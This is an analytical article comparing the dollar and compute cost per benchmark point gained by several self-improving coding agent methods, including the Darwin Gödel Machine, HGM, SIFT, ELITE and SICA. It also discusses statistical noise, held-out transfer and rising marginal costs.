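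Cost per point is not meaningful when the score falls. Dividing this run's $45 cost by its change of −0.7 points gives −$64 per point. Because lower values are supposed to mean greater efficiency, the formula would rank this run above every run that improved. Doubling the cost would make the run look even more efficient, at −$129 per point. The ε in Cost-per-Gain prevents division by zero but doesn't correct for negative gains. The only useful description is that the run produced no measurable held-out gain.

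The tests could easily have missed a real gain of a few points, because each had only 50 tasks. One task is worth two points, and the standard error of a 64% score is nearly 7 points. On SWE-bench Verified, two of the three final agents matched the initial agent's 64% and the third solved one task fewer. On Polyglot, one agent matched the initial agent and two solved one task fewer. These differences are too small to show that the search made the agents worse.

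A near-zero change in score can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. If a new agent solves five tasks the old one failed but fails five the old one solved, the score stays the same. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing the two agents task by task and reporting separately how many tasks the new one gained and lost.

The original DGM did better on this test. Its best agent from the SWE-bench run raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, a gain of 14.7 points on a benchmark the search had never used. Dividing the full $22,000 by that gain gives a cost of about $1,500 per held-out point, twice the cost of a point on the search tasks. The best agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%.

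The rerun with Qwen fell in between. Its final agent gained 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, at a cost of $21 per held-out point, and nothing on Polyglot. The SWE-bench gain amounts to three tasks in a single run, which is well within the noise.

Ren and colleagues suspect that repeated selection on the same tasks produces agents adapted to one benchmark. The starting point may also matter. The initial agent from 2025 solved only 20% of its tasks, and discoveries such as the string-replacing edit tool would help with almost any programming task. With DeepSeek, the initial agent already solved 64% of the tasks on both held-out benchmarks, so it may have had fewer general flaws to repair. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

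Which run cost less per point depends on whether the gain is measured on the search tasks or on held-out tasks. The rerun was about 430 times cheaper per point on the search tasks, but only the original has a cost per held-out point.

### Which comparisons are legitimate

A difference in cost per point reflects the quality of the search only if the runs used the same model, initial agent and tasks, and took place while prices were the same. The three DeepSeek runs meet these conditions. So do the original DGM run and its two control runs, as far as the paper describes them.

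The rerun used the same scaffold and tasks for both models over the same period, so comparing them is a fair way to choose a model for this search on these tasks. The comparison is weak evidence about the search itself, because the models differ in price, starting score and ability. The original paper's comparison between SWE-bench and Polyglot changes both the tasks and the model that attempts them, so it mainly shows that some benchmarks are cheaper to run.

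Comparing $733 with $1.69 violates all four conditions if differences between the scaffolds' prompts also count. The comparison shows how much cheaper it has become to run a program of this kind, but it isn't evidence that self-improvement has become 430 times more efficient.

The $354 per point from Weng and colleagues has a different flaw. To save money, they used the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first 40 of the 60 iterations and then switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5, both for modifying the agents and for attempting the tasks. The rise from 20.0% to 56.7% therefore combines a better scaffold with a better model. Isolating the scaffold's contribution would require the initial agent's score with Sonnet 4.5, and the gain would then probably be smaller and the cost per point higher. The problem matters less for their comparison of two methods, since both switched models on the same schedule.

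Readers can correct for some of these differences afterwards. They can use token counts to price two runs from the same list, as with the $326 above. That figure is rough because Ren and colleagues give only a single estimated total. Correcting for a stronger model or an easier set of tasks requires running both searches under the same conditions.

Better reporting would still help. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* reports that papers rarely separate the cost of improving an agent from the cost of testing it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* recommends reporting the budget for changes, the cost of evaluation and selection, later token and tool use, elapsed time, storage growth, and human supervision. The table has no price for the researchers' time on any DGM run, and that time could well be the largest cost of a $45 run.

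## Search methods that need less spending

Testing took most of the money in the DGM's SWE-bench run. Later methods therefore try to test less, or to get a larger gain from the same amount of testing. Their papers also allow better comparisons than $733 against $1.69, because most of them run the DGM or a close successor alongside the new method, with the same models and the same initial agent. (As before, costs per point are calculations from reported costs and scores.)

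### One test at a time

The DGM tests each child agent in fixed blocks of tasks as soon as it is created. A child that has failed nine tasks in a row is still tested on a tenth, even when that test could have gone to an older, more promising agent. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) separates creating agents from testing them. At each step, its system, HGM, either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on one more task.

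HGM also chooses parents differently. The DGM's formula favours agents with high scores. Wang and colleagues tested how well an agent's score predicts the best score among its descendants, and found a correlation of only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. HGM instead rates a parent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants (its clade). That measure had a correlation of 0.78, even after Wang and colleagues removed the results that overlapped with what they were predicting. Both figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the gap narrows, with correlations of 0.41 for the agent's own score and 0.51 for the pooled results.

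A simple rule decides between creating and testing:

create a new agent if (task evaluations so far)^0.6 ≥ number of agents

By this rule, the archive holds about 16 agents after 100 task evaluations and about 55 after 800. At 800, the average is 14 or 15 evaluations per agent, compared with 32 in the DeepSeek rerun of the DGM.

HGM chooses an agent by Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing trials among uncertain options. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the agent's passes plus one and its failures plus one, then picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough for HGM to pick it. As its results accumulate, its draws settle near its actual success rate.

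Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its only child solved 3 of 10, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its only child solved 8 of 10. Between A and B, the DGM's formula would choose A as the parent 73% of the time, because A's own score is higher. HGM pools the results, which gives A 9 passes and 11 failures and B 12 passes and 8 failures. It draws from Beta(10, 12) for A and Beta(13, 9) for B, with means of 45% and 59%, and B wins about 82% of the time. (In a real run, the two children would compete as well.)

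When HGM chooses an agent to test, it considers only each agent's own results, so B's child, with 8 passes and 2 failures, is most likely to get the next task. HGM also multiplies both parameters of each distribution by the total budget divided by the remaining budget, which narrows the distributions as the run goes on. When half the budget is spent, the multiplier is 2, and B's chance of beating A as a parent rises from 82% to about 90%.

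Wang and colleagues gave HGM and the DGM 800 task evaluations each. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, a large version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote the modifications and a small version attempted the tasks. The figures in the last column are calculated.

| Benchmark | Method | Score | CPU-hours | CPU-hours per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
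| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | DGM | 40.0% → 53.3% | 1,231 | 93 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | HGM | 40.0% → 56.7% | 517 | 31 |
| Polyglot | DGM | 20.3% → 27.1% | 2,385 | 351 |
| Polyglot | HGM | 20.3% → 30.5% | 347 | 34 |

The final scores on SWE-bench differ by two tasks out of 60, which is well within the noise. The difference in CPU-hours is much larger and appears on both benchmarks.

The experiments, including those with a third method, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, cost about $5,000 in total. Wang and colleagues don't break this down by method. Even if HGM's SWE-bench run had cost the full $5,000, each point gained would have cost $299, less than half of the original DGM's $733. Cheaper models probably explain most of the difference. The three methods made about 4,360 task evaluations in this comparison, so each evaluation cost at most $1.15 on average, compared with $5.83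 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Faster or less work?

HGM and the DGM both had 800 task evaluations, so HGM did not save time by running fewer tests. HGM runs many jobs in parallel, and a processor that finishes one immediately starts another, whereas the DGM tests a new child before it moves on. Wang and colleagues count allocated CPU-hours, which presumably include the time reserved processors spend waiting. They don't say how much of the saving comes from less waiting and how much from less computation.

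The reruns by Ren and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of HGM's speed advantage over the DGM comes from running more work in parallel. With DeepSeek and about 800 task evaluations each, the DGM took 43.2 hours and 2.9 billion tokens, and HGM took 15.7 hours and 2.1 billion tokens. HGM was therefore 2.8 times as fast, but the DGM used only 1.4 times as many tokens. If tokens are a fair measure of computation, parallel work accounts for the remaining factor of 2.0, which is about two-thirds of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. The reruns with Qwen give nearly the same split.

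Part of that factor comes from settings, because HGM had 20 parallel workers, while the DGM had one for self-modification and up to eight for testing. The breakdown also applies to elapsed time, so it doesn't carry over directly to the CPU-hours in the table. Only the token savings lower the dollar cost, which was $30 for HGM and $45 for the DGM.

HGM spends less, but its scores for individual agents are unreliable. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) points out that HGM draws tasks at random, so an agent can score well by getting easy ones. Running tests in parallel adds a bias, because easy tasks tend to finish first and inflate a new agent's early scores. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks and then do worse. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 evaluations, but the average agent in an 800-evaluation run gets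 only about 15.

### More gain from the same tests

When a DGM agent modifies itself, it works only from the record of its own lineage, so a useful tool from one branch of the archive has to be reinvented before another branch can use it. The Group-Evolving Agents method of Weng and colleagues shares these discoveries across branches.

Each iteration starts with two parents, which the program chooses by ranking agents on their score multiplied by the square root of their novelty. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those of the four agents most similar to it. The two parents pool their past code changes, along with the log and result of an attempt at a task that each had failed. Each parent then uses the whole pool to modify its own scaffold, producing one child.

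Thirty iterations with two children each produce as many agents as 60 iterations of the DGM, so Weng and colleagues give the same cost estimate for both methods, about $13,000 per run on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 20.0% to 71.0% with sharing and to 56.7% with the DGM, which works out to $255 and $354 per point. On Polyglot, it rose from 38.2% to 88.3% with sharing and to 68.3% with the DGM, or $30 and $50 per point. (These figures assume that both searches began with the same agent.)

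An inspection of the agents supports the explanation. Weng and colleagues list nine tool changes that drove the improvement on SWE-bench. The best agent from the sharing method had eight of them, and the best DGM agent had five. The DGM had also found the other four, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent.

The size of the advantage on SWE-bench is less certain than it appears, because the two scores seem to come from different numbers of tasks. The DGM's 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 but no whole number out of 500, while 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. If the DGM's best agent attempted only 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of more than 6 points. Both gains also include the effect of the mid-run switch to a stronger model.

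Sharing doesn't reduce the dollar cost of a run. The selection rule also makes the search narrower than the DGM's, because it always picks the two top-ranked agents as parents, whereas the DGM gives every agent a chance to be picked.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to HGM's search in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM). HGM bases each modification on one failed attempt. MGM can also show an agent the logs of two of its own attempts at different tasks, so that it can look for a shared weakness. A third kind of modification compares attempts at the same task by agents from two lineages. If one of them solved the task, the other can adapt what worked. All the logs come from tests the search has already run, so collecting them adds no cost.

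Liu and colleagues gave HGM and MGM the same initial agent, the same Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model, 200 task evaluations and 24 new agents. They ran the model on eight H100 graphics processors and measured the cost in hours:

| Benchmark | Method | Score | Hours | Processor-hours per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | HGM | 68.3% → 73.3% | 93.0 | 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | MGM | 68.3% → 78.3% | 96.1 | 77 |
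| Polyglot | HGM | 50.8% → 77.9% | 44.2 | 13.0 |
| Polyglot | MGM | 50.8% → 93.2% | 40.1 | 7.6 |

The last column multiplies the hours by eight. By this calculation, a point costs little more than half as much with MGM as with HGM on both benchmarks. The different kinds of modification used similar numbers of tokens, so MGM's gain did not come from longer prompts.

The SWE-bench result rests on three tasks out of 60, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few repeats. In a further test on Polyglot, MGM without the comparison between lineages scored 74.6%, less than plain HGM. Either that comparison accounts for most of MGM's gain or scores vary a good deal from run to run.

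MGM needs an archive in which agents from different lineages have attempted the same tasks. It creates this overlap by favouring tasks that some agent has already failed. Early in a run there is little to compare, so MGM behaves like HGM.

### A judge in place of some tests

Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada's system, SIFT, replaces some of the testing with cheaper judgments by a language model. After each modification, the model compares the new agent's code with that of up to ten strong agents in the archive, one pair at a time, and predicts which of the two is more likely to perform well. The model gets no benchmark tasks or results.

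A Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into a ranking, then assigns each agent i a strength θᵢ:

probability that agent i beats agent j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

SIFT chooses parents by combining the rank the judge gives an agent, the agent's rank by accuracy, and the number of times it has already been a parent. A new agent can become a parent before its tests finish, in which case SIFT uses the accuracy of the agent's own parent in place of the missing score. The two ranks also determine which agent SIFT tests next.

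One comparison by the judge cost 4.4 cents on average, so ten cost $0.44. That is about one-fourteenth of the $6.00 it cost to test an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks. Writing the modification cost $0.12.

With o3-mini attempting the tasks in both cases, SIFT raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 35.1%, while the original DGM reached 30.7% from the same start. Fu and colleagues give two costs for SIFT, $150 for 30 modifications in the text and $86.80 for 20 in a table. These work out to $7.18 and $4.15 per percentage point gained, compared with $29 to $48 for the DGM. However, the two methods used different models to write the modifications. SIFT used GPT-5 mini in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was no longer available.

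The $86.80 included $15.70 for the judge. After about $2.40 for the 20 modifications, the remaining $69 would pay for 11 full tests, so roughly half of the new agents probably never took one. (This is a calculation from average prices.)

The judge explains only part of the improvement. Without it, SIFT reached 29.8%, close to the DGM's score, with at most 30 modifications instead of 80. Three repeats with the judge scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, which suggests the judge added two to six points. Most of the speedup came from running modification and testing in parallel, in line with the estimate for HGM above.

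On the same Qwen models, SIFT reached 31.1% on Polyglot in 224 CPU-hours, and HGM reached 30.5% in 347 CPU-hours. The SIFT run cost $34.30, or about $3.09 per percentage point gained over an initial score of 20.0%.

The judge may be more useful for choosing the final agent than for saving money. Fu and colleagues ran SIFT on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal, and used 50 of them for the search. The agent with the best search score solved 19 of the 50, up from 14 for the initial agent. But over three tests on all 89 tasks, it averaged 28.1%, slightly below the initial agent's 29.2%. The judge's top choice solved 18 tasks in the search but averaged 36.7% on all 89.

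The judge had found in the code that the top scorer's main addition, a routine for checking its own answers, was off by default. One search is little evidence, so the result is only an example of how reading code can supplement a score.

SIFT relies on a capable judge. The best runs used GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the one attempting the tasks, and the Polyglot score fell from 35.1% to 31.6% when GPT-5 mini did the judging. Fu and colleagues also found that the judge ranks cautious changes above new machinery. Its single ranking can't show that an agent has improved on long debugging tasks but become worse at simple repairs.

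### A search with no task evaluations

Ren and colleagues' method, ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), uses no benchmark tasks during its search and keeps one current agent instead of an archive.

In each generation, the model lists seven limitations in the agent's code and proposes a remedy for each. The agent implements the seven changes separately, starting from the same parent. Ordinary scripts then check that each child compiles, loads its tools and has changed only permitted files. The agent reads summaries of all the children that pass, picks one to three whose changes fit together, studies their full code and merges their changes into the parent. The merged agent replaces the parent only if it passes a stricter set of checks.

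In one generation, a child could report whether a command had failed but still timed out on very long output. Another could return the long output but did not report failures. The merged agent did both. When a test command printed 100,000 lines and then failed, the agent returned every line and the correct error code.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with HGM and the DGM on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The initial agent scored 60.0% with DeepSeek and 33.3% with Qwen.

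| Model | Method | Task evaluations | Self-modifications per hour | Tokens (millions) | Hours | Cost | Final score | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DGM | 810 | 0.58 | 2,900 | 43.15 | $45 | 86.7% | $1.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | HGM | 800 | 3.77 | 2,100 | 15.66 | $30 | 88.3% | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ELITE | 0 | 16.35 | 80 | 4.90 | $8 | 85.6% | $0.31 |
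| Qwen-3.7-Plus | DGM | 820 | 0.58 | 2,500 | 48.33 | $125 | 50.0% | $7.49 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | HGM | 800 | 2.99 | 1,800 | 19.70 | $90 | 48.3% | $6.00 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | ELITE | 0 | 10.89 | 70 | 7.35 | $20 | 45.6% | $1.63 |

With the same model, each benchmark point gained cost about a fifth as much with ELITE as with the DGM. ELITE finished about one task behind the DGM with DeepSeek and nearly three tasks behind with Qwen. The scores for both methods with DeepSeek, and for ELITE with Qwen, are averages of three runs. The hours depend partly on the settings, because ELITE implemented up to seven changes at once.

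ELITE's cost also excludes testing whether the search worked. At the DGM rerun's price of 5.6 cents per task evaluation, testing the final agent once on all 60 tasks would add about $3.40 and raise the cost per point with DeepSeek to $0.44.

### The price of one self-modification

ELITE spends nothing on task evaluations, so its total cost can be used to estimate the cost of a self-modification. Multiplying the hourly rate of self-modifications by the hours gives 80 per run with either model, which matches ten generations of seven changes and one merger each. By that count, each self-modification cost $0.10 and used 1 million tokens with DeepSeek, and cost $0.25 and used 0.9 million tokens with Qwen. These figures include the cost of proposing the changes.

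The actual number of self-modifications may have been lower. Ren and colleagues traced one DeepSeek run and recorded only 48 changes and 7 mergers, because three of the ten generations failed before any merger. If $8 paid for only those 55 attempts, each cost about 15 cents and used about 1.5 million tokens.

A task evaluation in the DGM rerun used 3.6 million tokens, more than a self-modification, but cost only 5.6 cents. At 10 to 15 cents, a self-modification was roughly two to three times as expensive, probably because it involves more newly written code and less cached input. At that price, the rerun's 25 self-modifications would have cost $2.50 to $3.75, or 6% to 8% of the $45. This agrees with the earlier estimate that testing took more than 90% of the original run's cost.

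HGM made about 59 self-modifications with DeepSeek. At the same prices, they would have cost $6 to $9, or 20% to 30% of its $30 bill. Once a search tests each agent on fewer tasks, further cuts in testing save less.

### What ELITE's gain depends on

ELITE did better than HGM and the DGM on held-out tasks. With DeepSeek, its agents gained 9.3 points on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 5.3 points on 50 Polyglot tasks, at a cost of $0.86 and $1.51 per point gained. HGM gained 1.3 and 0.7 points, which is less than one task on each benchmark, and the DGM gained nothing. All three ELITE runs beat every HGM and DGM run on both benchmarks, but with only 50 tasks in each set, the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

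The method also improved a better scaffold, mini-swe-agent, a compact agent that people had already refined. Using Claude Opus 5.5, it raised the agent's SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3% and its scores on the two held-out sets by 8 and 6 points.

Ren and colleagues then changed or removed parts of ELITE, using DeepSeek throughout. They averaged the results of three runs each for the full version and the version without checks, and ran the other variants once each.

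| Variant | SWE-bench Pro (target) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Full ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Model picks one child, no merging | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| SIFT-style judge picks one child | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |
| Test scores pick one child | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| One change per generation | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
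| Seven changes written together | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| No structured proposals | 85.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| No checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The checks cost almost nothing, and without them the search made the agent worse. But they show only that an agent runs properly, not that it has improved. When Ren and colleagues later tested the seven children from one generation, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, but one scored 3.3% even though it had passed the checks. The merged agent scored 81.7%, far above the broken child but slightly below the best one. A search without task scores can't detect such a failure, or a merged agent that is slightly worse than its parent.

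Making one change per generation gave most of the gain on the target benchmark for $1.00 to $1.50 (ten self-modifications at 10 to 15 cents each), or 5 to 7 cents per point. But the resulting agent scored the same as the initial one on the held-out tasks. The extra exploration and merging in full ELITE seem to matter more for transfer than for the target score. Increasing the number of changes from seven to nine only partly fits this explanation, because it raised the target score to 88.9% but slightly lowered both held-out scores.

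Choosing children by test scores produced the best result on the target, 91.7%. This variant tested all seven children on 30 of the 60 target tasks in every generation and kept the top scorer. The 2,100 task evaluations over ten generations would cost about $118 at 5.6 cents each. Including the cost of the modifications, each point gained would cost about $4, nearly 13 times as much as with full ELITE. The agent gained six points more on the target than full ELITE, but it scored 3.3 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 7.3 points lower on Polyglot, where it fell below the initial agent.

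## How the cost of the next point changes during a run

The average cost per point describes a finished run. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for a run needs the marginal cost.

One can calculate it for each new record in the best-so-far score:

marginal cost per point = spending since the previous record / points added by the new record

For the DGM's SWE-bench run, Zhang and colleagues plot the best score so far at every iteration but state only the first and last values, 20.0% and 50.0%. The final best agent descends from the agent of iteration 56, so it must have appeared later. If each of the 80 iterations cost $275, the run had used at least $15,400, or 70% of its budget, when the best agent appeared.

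At a constant marginal cost, the best score would have stood at 41% after iteration 56. A higher score at that point would mean that the later points cost more than the earlier ones, and a lower score that they cost less. The output logs that Zhang and colleagues released could refine this, because spending was probably not even. (All marginal costs below are calculations too.)

### A run with a score for every iteration

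More information is public about the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a system much like the DGM. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) ran it for 15 iterations for about $7,000. They mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the original DGM run.

In each iteration, the best agent so far looks through the archive, picks an improvement and edits its own code. The new agent then takes the full set of tests, rather than being tested in stages as in the DGM. The tests include 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and two sets made for the experiment, one on editing files and one on finding where code defines a name.

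SICA chooses the best agent by a utility that includes cost and time:

utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

SICA measures cost and time per problem and caps them at $10 and 300 seconds. If an agent runs out of time, SICA halves its utility. Below these caps, saving $1 per problem raises utility as much as 5 points of score, and saving a minute raises it as much as 10 points. A cheaper or faster agent can therefore become the next parent even if it solves fewer tasks. The DGM's formula for choosing parents does not include cost.

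The scores below are for SWE-bench Verified only, while the costs and times are averages over all four sets of tests.

| Iteration | Score | Cost per problem | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | $1.91 | 130 |
| 1 | 14% | $1.71 | 124 |
| 2 | 17% | $2.45 | 151 |
| 3 | 22% | $1.84 | 127 |
| 4 | 38% | $2.70 | 148 |
| 5 | 30% | $2.17 | 135 |
| 6 | 37% | $2.21 | 134 |
| 7 | 33% | $2.15 | 135 |
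| 8 | 27% | $2.03 | 129 |
| 9 | 47% | $2.03 | 126 |
| 10 | 46% | $1.77 | 107 |
| 11 | 44% | $2.25 | 130 |
| 12 | 44% | $1.58 | 104 |
| 13 | 27% | $1.66 | 113 |
| 14 | 53% | $2.20 | 117 |
| 15 | 51% | $1.70 | 115 |

Testing seems to have accounted for most of the cost here too. If the two custom sets also had 50 problems each, testing all 16 agents cost about $6,470, or 92% of the total.

Spread evenly, the $7,000 comes to $467 per iteration. Four children set a record:

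| Iteration of record | Best score | Points gained | Iterations since last record | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 5 | 3 | $280 |
| 4 | 38% | 16 | 1 | $29 |
| 9 | 47% | 9 | 5 | $259 |
| 14 | 53% | 6 | 5 | $389 |

The run cost an average of $194 per point. That overstates the cost of the SWE-bench gain, since the money also paid for the other three sets of tests, but points still became expensive after iteration 4, although the first record wasn't the cheapest.

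The apparent rise in cost per point depends on where one divides the run. A point cost $89 up to iteration 4 and $342 after it, almost four times as much. Dividing the run after iteration 7 instead gives $156 and $249, a rise of only 60%. If someone looks at the results and then divides the run right after a big jump, the later part will nearly always look expensive.

Individual records are also noisy. With 50 tasks, a score has a standard error of up to 7 points, and the scores at iterations 12 to 14 went from 44% to 27% to 53%. The 38% at iteration 4 was probably somewhat lucky, because the next four agents averaged 32%. Averaging over several agents reduces the noise. The average score was about 18% for iterations 0 to 3, 33% for iterations 4 to 8, and 45% for iterations 9 to 15.

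Some of the early gain may have come from the time limit. Robeyns and colleagues stopped each attempt after five minutes, which they think lowered the initial scores. They attribute much of the early improvement to faster file editing and lower cost. With a longer limit, the initial agent would probably have scored higher, leaving fewer points to gain cheaply.

### ELITE's first step

In one DeepSeek run, ELITE, the search without task evaluations, made most of its gain in a single step. Ren and colleagues tested the agents it had kept after the run ended. The first merged agent to pass the checks, in generation 2 of 10, raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the remaining eight generations added 5.0 points.

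If the run cost the reported $8, spread evenly over its ten generations, the first two generations cost $1.60, or $0.07 per point gained. The other eight cost $6.40, or $1.28 per point, about 17 times as much.

Spending probably varied between generations, since generations 1, 3 and 7 failed before the agent had written any children and so must have cost little. If the other seven generations each cost an equal share of the $8, the first step cost $0.05 per point and the rest of the run cost $1.37 per point, a 26-fold increase.

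The later figure is very uncertain, whichever way the money is divided. On 60 tasks, a gain of 5.0 points is three tasks, and each of the two scores has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The true gain after generation 2 could be zero, which would leave the marginal cost without an upper limit, or it could be two or three times the measured gain. Two of the four later updates lowered the score.

The first step was easy to find, since six of the seven children in generation 2 each made most of the gain on their own. The initial agent had some obvious weaknesses, such as seeing only the first 10,000 characters of a file. Its test score of 60% may also have been low by chance. If its true success rate was 66%, the first step cost 10 cents per point instead of 7.

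ELITE's run with Claude Opus 5.5 had no such first step. It began with the more refined mini-swe-agent and accepted six updates in ten rounds:

| Agent | Score | Tasks solved of 60 | Tasks gained per accepted update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 71.7% | 43 | – |
| Accepted child 1 | 73.3% | 44 | 1 |
| Accepted child 3 | 80.0% | 48 | 2 |
| Accepted child 6 | 83.3% | 50 | 0.7 |

Ren and colleagues give no cost for this run. If each accepted update cost the same, the cheapest points came from the second and third updates, in the middle of the run. Gains of one or two tasks per update are too small to establish how the cost per point changed, but the run clearly had no large first gain like the 13 tasks in the DeepSeek run. The most likely reason is that it started from a better scaffold, though it also used a different model.

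Someone who cared only about the target score could have stopped the DeepSeek run after generation 2 and saved 80% of the money. The later generations may still have helped on other tasks. The held-out scores cover only the initial and final agents, so they don't show at which generation the held-out gain appeared.

### HGM with ten times the evaluations

Wang and colleagues ran HGM, which tests agents one task at a time, on SWE-bench Verified with two budgets. They compared the run with the smaller budget to the DGM. With the larger budget, HGM found an agent that solved 61.4% of the full benchmark, more than any human-designed agent using GPT-5 mini on the leaderboard at the time.

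| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Task evaluations | 800 | 8,000 |
| Benchmark tasks | 60 | 500 |
| Score | 40.0% → 56.7% | 53.2% → 61.4% |
| Task evaluations per point | 48 | 976 |
| Initial agent's tools | Bash and file editor | Bash only |
| Time limit per attempt | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Agents created, by HGM's rule | about 55 | about 220 |

A one-point gain took 20 times as many evaluations in the longer run as in the shorter one. But the runs also differed in other ways shown in the table, so putting them on one curve wouldn't establish that the first 800 evaluations bring most of the gain. The longer run began with a different scaffold and a higher score, gave its agents five times as long to work, and covered all 500 tasks instead of 60. A single curve would need the longer run's best score after 800 evaluations, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

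The short run's gain is also less precise than the long run's. If the results behave like independent random draws, the 95% range is about −1 to 34 points for the short run and about 2 to 14 for the long run. A lucky agent is less likely to get the top score on the long run's larger set of tasks, so the short run may look cheaper per point partly because of luck.

HGM also used only part of the extra evaluations to widen the search. Under its rule for creating agents, a tenfold budget yields four times as many agents. It used the rest to test each agent more often, about 36 times on average instead of 15.

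The long run's gain held up fairly well on held-out tasks. The score rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on the 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, that are not in SWE-bench Verified. The run used about 1,500 task evaluations for each percentage point gained on these tasks. Wang and colleagues give no separate dollar cost for the run. If the $5,000 they spent on their experiments includes it, each point gained on the search tasks cost at most $610.

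### The best of many draws

The marginal cost of a point can rise steeply even when no part of the search learns to make improvements. If one fixed modifier writes every child, and each child's score is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the best score so far is the highest draw.

Let x be a score in standard deviations above the average child, φ(x) the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) the chance that one child scores below x. All n children score below x with probability Φ(x)^n. The expected score of the best child follows from this:

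expected best of n = ∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

The next table gives the results. Its last column assumes a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a cost of $275 per child, the DGM's average. The costs in each row apply to the children added since the row above.

| Children | Expected best, in standard deviations | Added since row above | Children per standard deviation added | Cost per point |
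|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 6.5 | $180 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.33 | 30 | $840 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.29 | 68 | $1,900 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.27 | 150 | $4,100 |

A point costs 23 times as much over the last forty children as over the first ten. The modifier's quality and the cost per child stay constant, so the increase comes entirely from each new record being harder to beat than the last.

The same effect applies to HGM's tenfold budget. The expected best of about 55 draws is roughly 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and the expected best of about 220 is roughly 2.8. If HGM's agents were independent draws, ten times the evaluations would have raised the expected best by only about half a standard deviation.

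Luck in testing produces a similar curve. If 40 agents were no better than the DGM's initial agent, each with a 20% chance of solving any task, their scores on 60 tasks would have a standard error of about 5 points. The best of them would score about 31% on average. The run would appear to have gained 11 points, most of them early, even though no agent had improved. The DGM's 200-task test reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it, because the 200 include the 60 tasks on which the agent did well.

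Treating children as independent draws is too pessimistic in one respect, because children inherit their parents' improvements. Suppose a search makes eight children, keeps the best, makes eight more from that one, and continues this way for ten rounds in total. If each child's score is a draw centred on its parent's score, every round adds 1.42 standard deviations. The 80 children together add 14.2, compared with 2.43 for 80 independent draws. The marginal cost never rises, even though the modifier doesn't improve in this case either.

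Real runs lie somewhere between the two models. Wang and colleagues point out that the statistical theory behind HGM's rule for adding agents typically treats discoveries as independent draws, which ignores the family tree. But steady inheritance can't last if a scaffold has a limited number of flaws, because a search tends to find the large and obvious ones first. Ren and colleagues expect progress to depend on subtler problems once the easily identified ones are gone.

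Children may also be too similar. Robeyns and colleagues found that SICA's early ideas often led to variations on the same theme, and that a poor first idea, such as an excessive focus on caching open files, lowered the quality of later ones. Eighty similar children amount to fewer than eighty independent draws, so the curve flattens sooner.

### Ceilings and rising test costs

A benchmark's upper limit makes late points expensive. In ELITE's DeepSeek run, the first step added 1.09 to the log-odds of success and the later generations added 0.38. Assuming even spending, a unit of log-odds cost $1.47 at first and about $17 later. The cost rose 12-fold per unit of log-odds and 17-fold per percentage point, so the approach to 100% explains some of the rise but not most of it. The cost per gain in HGM's two runs differs 20-fold on either measure.

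The practical ceiling on a benchmark score can be well below 100%. In a second experiment, Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The initial agent averaged 76% and improved little. It included the reasoning model o3-mini, which alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. The main agent often passed the problem on to o3-mini, and the reasoning aids that SICA added may have disrupted o3-mini's own reasoning. A better scaffold could add little, so more iterations would have gained few points, however much was spent on them.

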